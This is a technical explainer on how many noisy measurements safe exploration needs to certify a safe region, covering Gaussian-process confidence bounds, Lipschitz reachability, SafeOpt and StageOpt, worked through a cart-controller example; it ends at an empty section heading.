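# How many samples safe exploration needs when the safety constraint is unknown and the safe region is certified in a phase of its own

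## The problem of learning what is safe by safe trials alone

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment when some experiments would do harm. A physician searching for the best setting of a spinal implant does not know beforehand which settings hurt the patient, and must not find out by trying them. An engineer tuning the controller of a flying robot faces much the same problem. Both can start from a setting they know to be harmless, take a measurement there, and conclude that very similar settings must also be harmless and can be measured next. Measurements are noisy, though, so a single one rarely justifies trying new settings, and the learner has to repeat measurements until the remaining doubt is small enough. The number of measurements needed often determines whether the method is practical, since a patient may tolerate dozens of trials but not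 a hundred thousand.

The problem comes up in Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimisation looks for the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, and uses a statistical model of the function to choose each new trial. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions in a system whose state changes in response. Two 2015 papers gave safe exploration much of its current form. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter et al. (2015) used a classifier to tell safe regions from unsafe ones and proved an upper bound on the probability of failure. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) combined safe exploration with a search for the best safe action. They tried their algorithm, SafeOpt, on film recommendations and spinal cord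 stimulation.

### The formal problem

Let D be the set of actions that the learner could in principle take. An objective f gives the payoff of each action. Safety functions g₁, …, gₙ give n further numbers, each with its own threshold hᵢ. An action x is safe when gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for every i. The learner knows the thresholds but not the functions. In round t it picks an action xₜ and receives noisy readings of f(xₜ) and of each gᵢ(xₜ). Its task is to

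maximise f(x) over x in D, subject to gᵢ(x) ≥ hᵢ for all i,

and it must do so while gᵢ(xₜ) ≥ hᵢ holds for all i in every round t. The second condition is what makes the problem unusual.

In the 2015 version by Sui and colleagues, the objective was also the safety function. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) separated the two in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, because a robot can perform well and still be dangerous. For example, a controller with high gain may track its target closely on average but overshoot. A safety function could be the smallest distance to an obstacle along the robot's path. The case of one safety function g and one threshold h covers most of what matters for counting samples.

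Each reading equals the true value plus an error with mean zero. The usual assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Safety depends on the true value g(x), so a safe action can produce a reading below the threshold. If g(x) lies 0.05 above the threshold and the error is normal with σ = 0.1, about 31% of readings fall below it. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) defines the constraint on the noisy reading itself. That constraint is harder to guarantee because normal noise can push any reading below any threshold. Theorems on safe exploration generally concern g.

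### A running example

For example, a controller with one adjustable gain x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, moves a cart along a track. After each run, a sensor measures how much more clearance than required the cart kept from the end of the track. This measurement is a noisy reading of g(x).

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Actions D | gains x in [0, 1] |
| Seed set S₀ (actions known to be safe at the start) | the gain 0 |
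| Threshold h | 0 |
| True safety value | g(x) = 0.4 for every gain, unknown to the learner |
| Assumed Lipschitz constant L | 2: g changes by at most 2 per unit of gain |
| Noise σ | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1: the full width to which the learner must narrow its interval for g(x) |
| Failure probability δ | 0.05 |

The example is about as easy as the problem gets, since every gain is safe. All the measurements are used to prove this, so the example shows how many measurements certification needs on its own.

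### Why the learner needs a seed and some smoothness

Suppose the learner models g as a random function with mean 0, and the safety threshold is also 0. Before any data arrive, every gain then has an even chance of being unsafe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) assumes a seed set of safe points because a zero-mean prior does not identify any point as safe with high probability. The seed set can be a single safe action, as in the problem statement of *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a simulation or an engineer's domain knowledge can often supply parameters that are safe but perform poorly.

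A seed alone leads nowhere. If g could jump arbitrarily between neighbouring actions, a thousand readings at the gain 0 would carry no information about the gain 0.001. Some regularity assumption has to connect the actions that the learner has tried with those it has not. The simplest one is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for all pairs of actions, where d is a distance. With L = 2 and exact knowledge that g(0) = 0.4, the learner can conclude that g(x) ≥ 0.4 − 2x, and every gain up to 0.2 is safe.

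With noise the learner never knows g exactly. Sui and colleagues therefore asked in 2015 what a learner could certify if it knew g up to an error of ε on the actions already certified. One step of such reasoning enlarges a set S to

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : g(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S}.

The reachable safe set is the result of applying the step to the seed set repeatedly until no new actions enter. In the running example, one step covers a distance of 0.15, because 0.4 − 0.1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0, and repeated steps cover the whole interval. If the tolerance were 0.4, the step would have length zero and the learner would never leave the gain 0. A learner with only the Lipschitz assumption and an accuracy of ε cannot certify any action outside the reachable safe set, so the sensible goal is to find the best action inside it.

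That goal can fall well short of the true optimum. Suppose that gains below 0.3 and above 0.6 are safe and those in between are not. With a valid L, a Lipschitz argument that starts below 0.3 can never certify a gain above the gap, such as 0.65. It would also have to certify every gain on the way there, since those are closer to the starting point, and some of them are unsafe. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem by placing stronger requirements on the seed set. For linear constraints, the required seed set grows only linearly with the dimension, but the approach helps only if someone can vouch for those actions.

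### Kernels, Gaussian processes and the norm of a function

A Lipschitz constant limits how much g can change between two actions, but it offers no way to pool noisy readings from several nearby actions. A kernel allows this through a function k(x, x′) that gives the strength of the correlation between the values of g at two actions. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls with distance. With ℓ = 0.2, the kernel equals 0.88 for gains 0.1 apart, 0.61 for gains 0.2 apart and 0.04 for gains 0.5 apart.

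A Gaussian process (GP) turns the kernel into a probability distribution over functions: the values of g at any finite set of actions have a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by k. After t readings the distribution is again a Gaussian process. If its prior mean is zero, its new mean and variance at an action x are

μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x).

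Here yₜ is the list of readings, kₜ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the measured actions, Kₜ is the table of kernel values among the measured actions, and I is the identity matrix. The noise level is σ, while σₜ(x) is the remaining uncertainty about g(x).

Suppose the first reading, at the gain 0, is 0.4. With the kernel above and σ = 0.1, the mean at 0 becomes 0.396 and the standard deviation drops from 1 to about 0.10. At the gain 0.2 the mean is 0.24 but the standard deviation is still 0.80, and at the gain 1 neither has changed. A hundred readings at the gain 0 would lower the standard deviation there to 0.01 but leave it at 0.80 at the gain 0.2. So the learner gains little by continuing to measure at the seed. It has to move outwards, but it may go only as far as it has certified. The variance depends on where the learner took its readings and not on their values, which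 is a large part of why one can bound the number of measurements in advance.

A Gaussian process treats g as random. Many guarantees treat g as fixed and unknown instead, and limit its complexity. They use the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the kernel, a space of functions built from weighted sums g(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) and their limits. Every function in it has a norm, which for a finite sum satisfies

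‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Functions that change sharply have large norms. With ℓ = 0.2, a function that equals 0.4 at both the gain 0 and the gain 0.1 has a norm of at least 0.41, while one that falls from 0.4 to −0.4 between them has a norm of at least 1.65. Assuming a bound B on the norm therefore rules out sudden drops to unsafe values. For this kernel, the bound also implies a Lipschitz constant of B/ℓ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With B = 1.65 that constant is 8.25, slightly above the slope of magnitude 8 that the falling function must have somewhere.

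Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain how closely the random and fixed views of g agree. The GP mean coincides with the estimate from kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth RKHS function to the data without using probability. For noise-free readings, the GP standard deviation at x equals the largest error the estimate can make there when g has norm 1. The two views are still different assumptions about g, although Sui and colleagues (2018) introduced them as equivalent. If the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability one, though under suitable conditions it belongs to a slightly larger space. The difference affects the meaning of δ, which covers unlucky noise in both views but also covers an unlucky draw of g when g is random.

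Algorithms differ in which of these assumptions they use. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants of SafeOpt compute their safe sets from the Gaussian process alone, with no Lipschitz bound. The review by Stenger and colleagues also covers a method that instead bases safety on a known Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise.

### Problems that look similar

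Constrained Bayesian optimisation has the same objective and the same unknown constraints, but only the final answer has to satisfy them. A violation along the way uses up a trial and has no other penalty. A constrained optimiser could therefore try the gain 1 in its first round. If there were a single boundary between safe and unsafe gains and the readings were noise-free, it could locate the boundary to within 0.01 by halving the interval seven times, though some of the trials would be unsafe. In safe exploration, the learner has to approach the boundary from the safe side. Stenger and colleagues place a third variant between the two, in which the learner is allowed a limited number of failures.

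A guarantee that each trial is safe with high probability is weaker than a guarantee that the whole run is. If each trial is safe with probability 0.95 and failures are independent, a run of fourteen trials will more likely than not include an unsafe one (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49), and a run of a hundred almost certainly will. Joint safety requires that, with probability at least 0.95, no trial in the run is unsafe. One crude way to obtain it for a hundred trials is to hold each trial to a failure probability of 0.0005, because the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the trials' failure probabilities.

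Safe exploration theorems usually get joint safety more cheaply, and the proof in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) is a short example. Consider the event that all the learner's confidence bounds on g are correct, at every state and in every round. It has probability at least 1 − δ. On this event the proof proceeds by induction:

- The seed set is safe by assumption.
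- Suppose everything certified before round t is safe. A state s enters the certified set only if some certified state s′ has a lower bound l(s′) with l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h.
- Since g(s′) ≥ l(s′), the Lipschitz assumption gives g(s) ≥ h, and s is safe too.

The argument allocates δ only once, to the confidence bounds, however many trials follow. It also needs both the seed and the Lipschitz constant. The failures it allows for are far from independent, because if a bound is wrong, a whole series of trials may be unsafe.

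Reinforcement learning often uses an even weaker notion of safety. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares this formulation with six others. Meeting the budget can guarantee little about how often episodes are unsafe. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, each unsafe step costs 1, and the budget is 1. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every episode meets the budget. So does a policy that is safe in 99 episodes out of 100 and unsafe at every step of the remaining one. The probability that an episode includes an unsafe step is 1 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second.

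A tight enough budget does imply joint safety within an episode, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality given by Wachi and colleagues. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea. For an episode of T + 1 steps, it gives each unsafe state a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state a cost of −δ/(T + 1), and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability that any occur. The converse fails, since the policy with one disastrous episode in a hundred has a joint failure probability of 0.01 but an expected number of unsafe steps of 1.

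A budget of this kind also does not by itself restrict the policies the learner runs during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the stricter case, in which the constraints must hold almost surely during training as well. Constraints on every step are considerably harder to satisfy than budgets, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), and practitioners often enforce them with an external mechanism such as a safety filter.

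### Sample complexity and two kinds of certification phase

Sample complexity is the number of measurements needed to reach tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An upper bound gives a number that is enough for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound gives a number that every algorithm in a given class needs. In reinforcement learning, the unit is often an episode rather than a measurement. Halving ε typically requires four times as many measurements, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. The count also depends on what the learner has to show at the end, and "a separate certification phase" has two meanings in this context.

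A learner can certify a region of actions as safe before it optimises within that region. StageOpt, a 2018 algorithm by Sui and colleagues, first enlarges the certified safe set in an expansion phase and only then looks for the best action. This suits problems in which safety and performance require different measurements. In a clinical trial, for instance, the first stage could consist only of questions about the patient's comfort. Every action tried in the expansion phase must itself be safe, and the samples counted here are those the learner uses before optimisation begins.

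In the other meaning, held-out certification, someone tests the finished policy on fresh data after learning ends. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) addresses whether to deploy a trained policy, and concentrates the tests near the boundary where the policy starts to fail and where the results matter most to the decision. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), the corresponding count is the number of calibration examples at which a task passes certification in half of the random draws.

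The two phases require different assumptions. To certify the gain 0.7 from the seed, the learner needs a valid L and a chain of safe trials that leads there. In a simple held-out test, the tester runs the cart repeatedly at the gain 0.7 and counts the failures. This requires no assumption about neighbouring gains, but the tester needs a place where a failure does no serious harm.

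## How noisy measurements give a guaranteed lower bound

To certify an action x, the learner needs a number that lies below g(x) with high probability. The simplest way to get one is to measure x repeatedly and take the average. Suppose the errors of the n readings are independent and sub-Gaussian. In exact terms, each error e satisfies

E[exp(u·e)] ≤ exp(u²σ²/2) for every number u.

The average of n such errors satisfies the same inequality with σ²/n in place of σ². If ȳ is the average reading, Markov's inequality gives, for any positive a and u,

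P(ȳ − g(x) ≥ a) ≤ exp(−ua + u²σ²/(2n)).

The right-hand side is smallest at u = na/σ², where it equals exp(−na²/(2σ²)). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so the average is off by a or more with probability at most 2·exp(−na²/(2σ²)). An interval of full width ε corresponds to a = ε/2, and the failure probability is then at most δ if

n ≥ 2σ² ln(2/δ) / (ε/2)².

In the running example, 2 × 0.01 × 3.69 / 0.0025 ≈ 29.5, so 30 measurements are enough. With probability at least 95%, the average at the gain 0 is within 0.05 of the true value 0.4. The lower end of the interval is then at least 0.3, which certifies every gain up to 0.15 when L = 2. Measuring at seven points (0, 0.15, 0.30 and so on up to 0.90) covers all gains. All seven intervals must hold at once, which a union bound guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ if each interval fails with probability at most δ/7. This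 raises the logarithm from ln 40 to ln 280, so each point needs 46 measurements instead of 30, for a total of 322.

The number of measurements is proportional to σ²/ε². Either halving the tolerance to 0.05 or doubling the noise to 0.2 raises it from 30 to 119. The failure probability δ matters much less, since lowering it from 0.05 to one in a million takes 117 measurements, slightly fewer than halving the tolerance. A learner that needs only the lower end of the interval can replace ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), which reduces the original 30 measurements to 24.

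### Looking at the readings along the way

This calculation assumes that n is fixed before the first reading. In practice, a learner checks the lower bound after every reading and moves on as soon as it is high enough, so the 5% no longer applies. With normal errors, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the running average will eventually differ from g(x) by more than any fixed multiple of σ/√n, so a learner that keeps checking will at some point see an interval that excludes g(x).

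One remedy is to give the t-th look a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²), since these shares add up to δ. A more economical one uses Ville's inequality. It concerns a non-negative random quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected next value never exceeds its present one, such as the fortune of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. The probability that the quantity ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, apply the inequality to a quantity that becomes large when the accumulated errors do. For a single action, and any ρ > 0 chosen beforehand, their formula reduces to

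|ȳₙ − g(x)| ≤ (σ/n) · √((n + ρ)(2 ln(1/δ) + ln(1 + n/ρ))) for every n at once.

With ρ = 5, the right-hand side drops to 0.05 at n = 37 in the running example, so being able to look at the data after every reading requires seven more measurements.

### One interval for every action

A Gaussian process uses readings at one gain to estimate the constraint at nearby gains too, whereas averaging treats each gain separately. With the squared-exponential kernel and length scale 0.2, a hundred readings at gain 0 leave a standard deviation of 0.47 at gain 0.1. Another hundred at gain 0.2 reduce it to 0.17, even though the learner has never measured at 0.1. If the learner takes the second hundred at 0.1 instead, the standard deviation at the midpoint, 0.05, is 0.045.

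A standard deviation is not yet a guarantee when g is a fixed function. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a bound that safe Bayesian optimisation often uses to obtain one. They assume that

- g has an RKHS norm of at most B;
- the kernel satisfies k(x, x) ≤ 1;
- each error is sub-Gaussian given everything that happened before it.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action x and every round t of a run of T rounds satisfy

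|g(x) − μₜ₋₁(x)| ≤ βₜ · σₜ₋₁(x), where βₜ = B + σ√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The guaranteed lower bound on g(x) is therefore μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x). In this theorem the formulas for the mean and the standard deviation contain a regulariser λ = 1 + 2/T where the usual ones have the noise variance σ². The maximum information gain γ_T is

γ_T = max over x₁, …, x_T of ½ ln det(I + K_T/λ),

where K_T is the table of kernel values among the T actions. If g were a random draw from the Gaussian process and the noise were normal with variance λ, this would be the largest amount of information that T readings could carry about g. Its size depends on how strongly the actions are correlated. A hundred readings of a single action give ½ ln(1 + 100/λ), which is 2.3 for λ = 1. A hundred readings of uncorrelated actions would give 50 ln(1 + 1/λ), or 35. Smooth kernels on an interval stay much closer to the first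 figure, but γ_T can grow quickly with the dimension.

The proof splits the error of μₜ₋₁(x) into two parts. The first would remain even if the readings had no noise, because the estimate shrinks towards zero and has no data in some places. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most Bσₜ₋₁(x). Chowdhury and Gopalan bound the second, which comes from the noise, by σₜ₋₁(x) times the size of the accumulated noise, measured relative to how much the learner has already sampled in each direction. They control that size at all times with an argument similar to the gambler's, which produces the γₜ₋₁ and ln(1/δ) terms. The 1 under the root comes from the small extra 2/T in the regulariser.

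B must bound the norm ‖g‖ itself, but the StageOpt theorem uses the squared norm in its condition, ‖g‖² ≤ B. This is harmless if B is at least 1, because the norm is then also at most B. But if B = 0.25, the squared condition allows a norm of 0.5, and the intervals would be too narrow.

A guarantee for all actions at once requires more measurements at any one of them than a guarantee for that action alone. B = 1 is a reasonable bound for the cart because a function that stays between 0.35 and 0.40 on the whole interval can have a norm of 0.76 in the RKHS of the squared-exponential kernel, although an exactly constant g does not belong to that space. The last two rows below use a variant of the theorem that replaces γ with the information in the readings actually taken and allows any λ. All readings are at a single gain.

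| Type of interval | Readings until the full width is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| One gain, n fixed in advance | 30 |
| One gain, valid after every reading | 37 |
| Gaussian process with λ = 0.01, all gains, valid after every reading | 96 |
| Gaussian process with λ = 1, all gains, valid after every reading | 734 |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from B. With λ = 1 and 734 readings, the bound allows 0.037 for shrinkage, while a value of 0.4 actually shrinks by about 0.0005. The allowance is larger because the theorem has to hold at every action for the worst function of norm B, and most functions are far from that worst case.

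### How tight the interval can be

The 2010 analysis of GP-UCB, an algorithm that always tries the action with the highest upper bound, used the multiplier √(2B² + 300γₜ₋₁ ln³(t/δ)) and assumed bounded noise. For B = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and δ = 0.05, this multiplier is about 812, while current bounds with the same regulariser give about 5.0. The older bound therefore requires more than twenty thousand times as many readings at a point, because the number needed grows with the square of the multiplier.

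Whitehouse and colleagues rederive a bound from a 2013 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, which they say researchers on kernel methods had largely overlooked. It holds for any regulariser and has a shorter proof. By matching the regulariser to the smoothness of the kernel, they show that GP-UCB's average loss per round goes to zero for the Matérn kernels, a family that allows rougher functions than the squared-exponential kernel. Earlier analyses could not show this in general. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, use the log-determinant of the data in place of γ, as in the last two rows of the table. They note that such bounds are typically less conservative, but the learner can compute them only after it has the data, so planning the number of samples in advance still requires γ_T.

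Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, showed that further improvement is limited. They constructed a kernel and a rule for choosing actions under which, with probability at least 6/11, the error at one fixed point is at least a constant times B plus a noise term proportional to √γ. The rule chooses each action from the errors of earlier readings, so that errors that would otherwise cancel add up in one direction. Intervals computed from the data have the same problem in this example. If the actions are fixed before any readings are taken, the multiplier needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of readings, under suitable conditions on the kernel. A safe learner cannot easily fix its actions in advance, because the readings determine which actions it may try. Whether √γ is also necessary for the Matérn and squared-exponential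 kernels is an open question.

Many practitioners replace the formula with heuristics because the rigorous bounds are often too conservative to be useful, but this voids the guarantees, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) observe in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. They offer less conservative bounds that remain rigorous. In the running example, with λ = 0.01 and a multiplier fixed at 2, the interval reaches the required width after 16 readings instead of 96, but no theorem then guarantees the certificates.

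### Why certificates are never withdrawn

Each round gives a new interval for every action, and it can be wider than the previous one because the multiplier βₜ grows with t, while the standard deviation hardly changes at actions far from the latest readings. At an action with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, a rise of βₜ from 3.9 to 4.1 moves the lower bound from 0.01 to −0.01. The action would lose its certificate even though we had learned nothing new about it.

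StageOpt therefore intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones:

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ [μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x)].

The lower end of Cₜ(x) can only rise, so the certified safe set can only grow. In Sui and colleagues' algorithm, the interval at each seed action starts as [h, ∞), so the seeds stay certified whatever the readings are.

Intersecting the intervals does not weaken the probability guarantee, because the theorem covers all rounds together and the intersection contains g(x) whenever all the intervals do. It also provides a check on the model, since an empty intersection proves that at least one interval was wrong, either by chance or because an assumption about B or the noise was invalid. But if a lower bound is too high, later readings cannot correct it.

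### When the assumption about the noise is wrong

Sub-Gaussian noise is a fairly broad class that includes normal errors with standard deviation σ and mean-zero errors that never exceed σ in size. The error distribution can change from round to round, as long as the same σ works for every round.

Assuming too small a σ is dangerous. Suppose the learner assumes σ = 0.1 and takes its 30 readings, but the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.2. The interval of ±0.05 around the average then misses the true value with probability 17%, compared with 0.6% if the standard deviation were 0.1. Assuming too large a σ is safe but wastes readings. A learner that assumes 0.2 when the truth is 0.1 takes 119 readings when 30 would be enough. The learner may also try to estimate the noise. Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017), in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*,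 adapt the variance and the regulariser as the data arrive.

The theorem still applies when noise varies with the action, as long as σ is large enough for the noisiest action, but this wastes measurements on the others. If the clearance sensor had a noise of 0.02 at low gains and 0.1 at high ones, 2 readings would be enough at a low gain where a uniform σ = 0.1 requires 30. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a bound that can use such differences. It relies on an upper bound on the variance that may change from round to round, but the learner must know it before taking each reading.

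Heavy-tailed noise is a more serious problem, because no σ makes the sub-Gaussian inequality true. If we know only that the errors have standard deviation 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality requires σ²/(δ(ε/2)²) = 80 readings in the running example. For δ equal to one in a million, it requires four million, compared with 117 under the sub-Gaussian formula. With more robust estimators than the plain average, such as the median of several group averages, the number of readings again depends logarithmically on δ, but with a larger constant. For kernel methods, *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives bounds that can be used to compute the multiplier for GP-UCB under broader noise assumptions.

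Another approach assumes only that no measurement error exceeds a known size. The interval at x then contains every value that a function with a small enough norm could take there while passing within that distance of every measurement. If the assumptions hold, the interval is certain to contain the true value, so no δ is needed. In one experiment in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), with measurements on a grid and strong noise, these intervals had an average width of 20, compared with 1,090 for intervals from a Gaussian process. Doubling the assumed noise bound increased the average width of the first kind to 36, and doubling the assumed norm increased it to 24.

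Flynn and Reeb (2024) note in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* that these intervals need not shrink to a point. Unless errors are assumed to average out to zero, a sensor could always read 0.05 too high. With a noise bound of 0.1 and a true value of 0.4, every reading would be 0.45, and the data at that gain would leave every value from 0.35 to 0.55 possible, even after a thousand readings. Repeating the measurement would then not be enough to reach the tolerance of 0.1.

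### Simulating the noise, or the whole function

A simulator can also replace the inequality for the noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, December 2025) assumes that the learner can draw samples from the noise distribution, whatever its shape. In each round the algorithm draws artificial errors and uses the largest absolute value as a bound on the real error. With the paper's settings and a single unknown function, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the two-hundredth. The draws usually take only computing time, so they do not add to the number of experiments. The method still requires the RKHS norm of g, and it requires a specific noise distribution, whereas the sub-Gaussian assumption requires only σ.

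The multiplier is B plus a term proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared error bounds so far. This treats the errors as if they never cancelled, so if the learner keeps measuring one action, the half-width of each new interval levels off near the bound on a single error. In the running example, that bound would typically be between 0.26 and 0.29, far above the required 0.05. The method suits problems where the noise is small compared with the tolerance. In the paper's first experiment, the algorithm performed about as well as the standard one, with errors of at most 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1.

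Tokmak and colleagues prove that their algorithm is safe and that its result is close to the best reachable action once it stops. The number of rounds until it stops is less certain. Their condition requires t to be at least a constant times βₜ²γₜ/ε², which also depends on t. They say that finite-time convergence requires βₜ to grow no faster than √t, that they have not proved this bound, and that some noise models violate it. In a simulation of a robot arm, βₜ stayed within the bound over 200 rounds and no trial was unsafe. Even if βₜ grew at exactly √t, the right-hand side would grow at least as fast as t, so the condition could hold only if the noise were again small relative to the tolerance. The theorem therefore does not give a sample complexity in the usual sense.

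As worded, the theorem's safety guarantee covers all rounds together with probability 1 − ν, but the result it relies on limits the failure probability to ν in each round separately. In the experiments, ν was 0.1. In practice, the bounds are conservative because most errors are much smaller than the largest of a hundred draws.

In an experiment with heavy-tailed noise, the new method stayed safe and the standard one did not, but this is weak evidence that heavy tails caused the failure. The standard method ran with σ = 0.00001, while the actual noise grew with the action and had a standard deviation of about 0.11 halfway along the range. An error that large in σ could cause violations under normal noise too.

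*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the idea from the noise to the unknown function. In every round, the algorithm draws many complete functions from a random model supplied by the user, adjusts each to agree with the readings up to simulated noise, and takes the lowest and highest values at each action as the interval. With 1,000 possible actions, the classical theory required 21,338 functions. A refinement that counts how many functions reach an edge of the interval at some action needed 1,877 draws in total. The method needs no norm bound and can handle functions with jumps.

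In exchange, the user must assume that the true function, given the readings, behaves like one more draw from the simulator. This is a strong assumption, and the paper acknowledges that its way of adjusting the draws generally differs from the correct Bayesian update. The theorem guarantees that each trial, taken separately, is safe with probability at least 1 − ν. It doesn't guarantee that all trials in a run are safe or that the algorithm converges, and it doesn't bound the number of measurements. The algorithm also recomputes its safe set in every round without intersecting the new intervals with earlier ones, so an action can lose its certificate. With ν = 0.1 and independent trials, the guarantee allows the chance that all twenty trials in a run are safe to be as little as 12%. In a test that tuned a real pendulum's controller for twenty rounds, no trial was unsafe.

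## How the certified region grows and what it costs

The plan to certify the whole interval with 322 measurements, 46 at each of seven gains, relied on g being 0.4 everywhere. We used that fact to choose where to measure and when to stop. A learner that doesn't know this has to decide after each reading which action to measure next and whether the region can still grow.

### How far safe steps can reach

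Applying the operator R_ε repeatedly to the seed set S₀ gives the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S₀). When ε = 0, this set is R̄₀(S₀), the actions a learner could certify if it knew g exactly on every action it had already certified.

In the running example both sets are the whole interval, but they differ if the clearance falls as the gain rises. Suppose g(x) = 0.4 − 0.5x, L is still 2, and the learner chooses among 101 gains spaced 0.01 apart. Gains up to 0.80 are safe. With ε = 0.1, the first step reaches 0.15 and the next ones reach 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40. The steps get shorter because the clearance is shrinking. The set stops growing at 0.57, after twelve steps, because another step would be shorter than the spacing between gains. Halving the tolerance moves the end to 0.67 but takes about four times as many readings per gain, and exact readings would move it to 0.77. The tolerance therefore determines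 how much of the safe region the learner leaves uncertified, as well as how many readings it needs.

With several safety functions, an action enters the certified region only if it passes for all of them, but the evidence for each may come from a different neighbour. For example, a measured gain on one side might provide the bound on the cart's clearance, while a measured gain on the other side provides the bound on its motor temperature.

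### SafeOpt step by step

SafeOpt does not know g to within ε, so it uses the lower bound l_t(x) and the upper bound u_t(x) that the readings so far provide. SafeOpt-MC, the version for multiple constraints by Berkenkamp and colleagues, takes a reading of every function in each trial and repeats four steps:

1. **Certify.** The certified safe set S_t consists of every action x for which some x′ in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. With several safety functions, this must hold for each.
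2. **List the maximisers.** These are the certified actions whose upper bound on the payoff is at least as high as the best lower bound. If three gains have payoff intervals [0.5, 0.9], [0.6, 0.7] and [0.1, 0.55], the last one drops out, because 0.55 is less than 0.6.
3. **List the expanders.** The set of expanders, G_t, consists of every certified action x for which u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S_t. If g(x) turned out to be as high as its upper bound, the learner could certify a new action.
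4. **Measure.** Among the maximisers and expanders, the learner picks the action with the widest interval for any of the functions, measures it and updates the model.

At any time, the learner can recommend the certified action with the highest lower bound on its payoff.

For example, suppose the certified set in the sloping version of the cart problem ends at 0.40 and the upper bound at the gain 0.10 is also 0.40. Even a true value of 0.40 at that gain would certify gains only up to 0.30, which are already certified. So the gain 0.10 is not an expander, and the learner takes no more readings there unless its payoff might be the best. An algorithm that measures the most uncertain action in the entire certified set would keep returning to such gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that, with most common kernels, the widest intervals are usually at the edge of the certified set. SafeOpt-MC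 therefore uses its early trials almost entirely for expansion.

SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt define an expander differently when there are several safety functions. SafeOpt-MC counts an action if it could help to certify a new action for at least one safety function. StageOpt, as printed by Sui and colleagues, requires the action to pass this test for all of them. An action that provides the missing evidence about clearance but too little about temperature would then not count, and the learner might never measure it often enough. The proof for StageOpt treats one safety function at a time, so it does not cover this case.

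### Why the trials are safe, and a limit on growth

The induction that proved joint safety for one safety function also works for several. When x enters S_t, each safety function has its own x′ in S_{t−1} with l_t(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, so the argument applies to each function separately.

The same inequality limits how far the certified set can grow. If the intervals are correct, g(x′) is at least l_t(x′), so g(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h whenever the learner certifies x from x′. This is the condition for a step of R₀, so the certified set stays inside R̄₀(S₀) however many readings the learner takes.

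### What one enlargement costs

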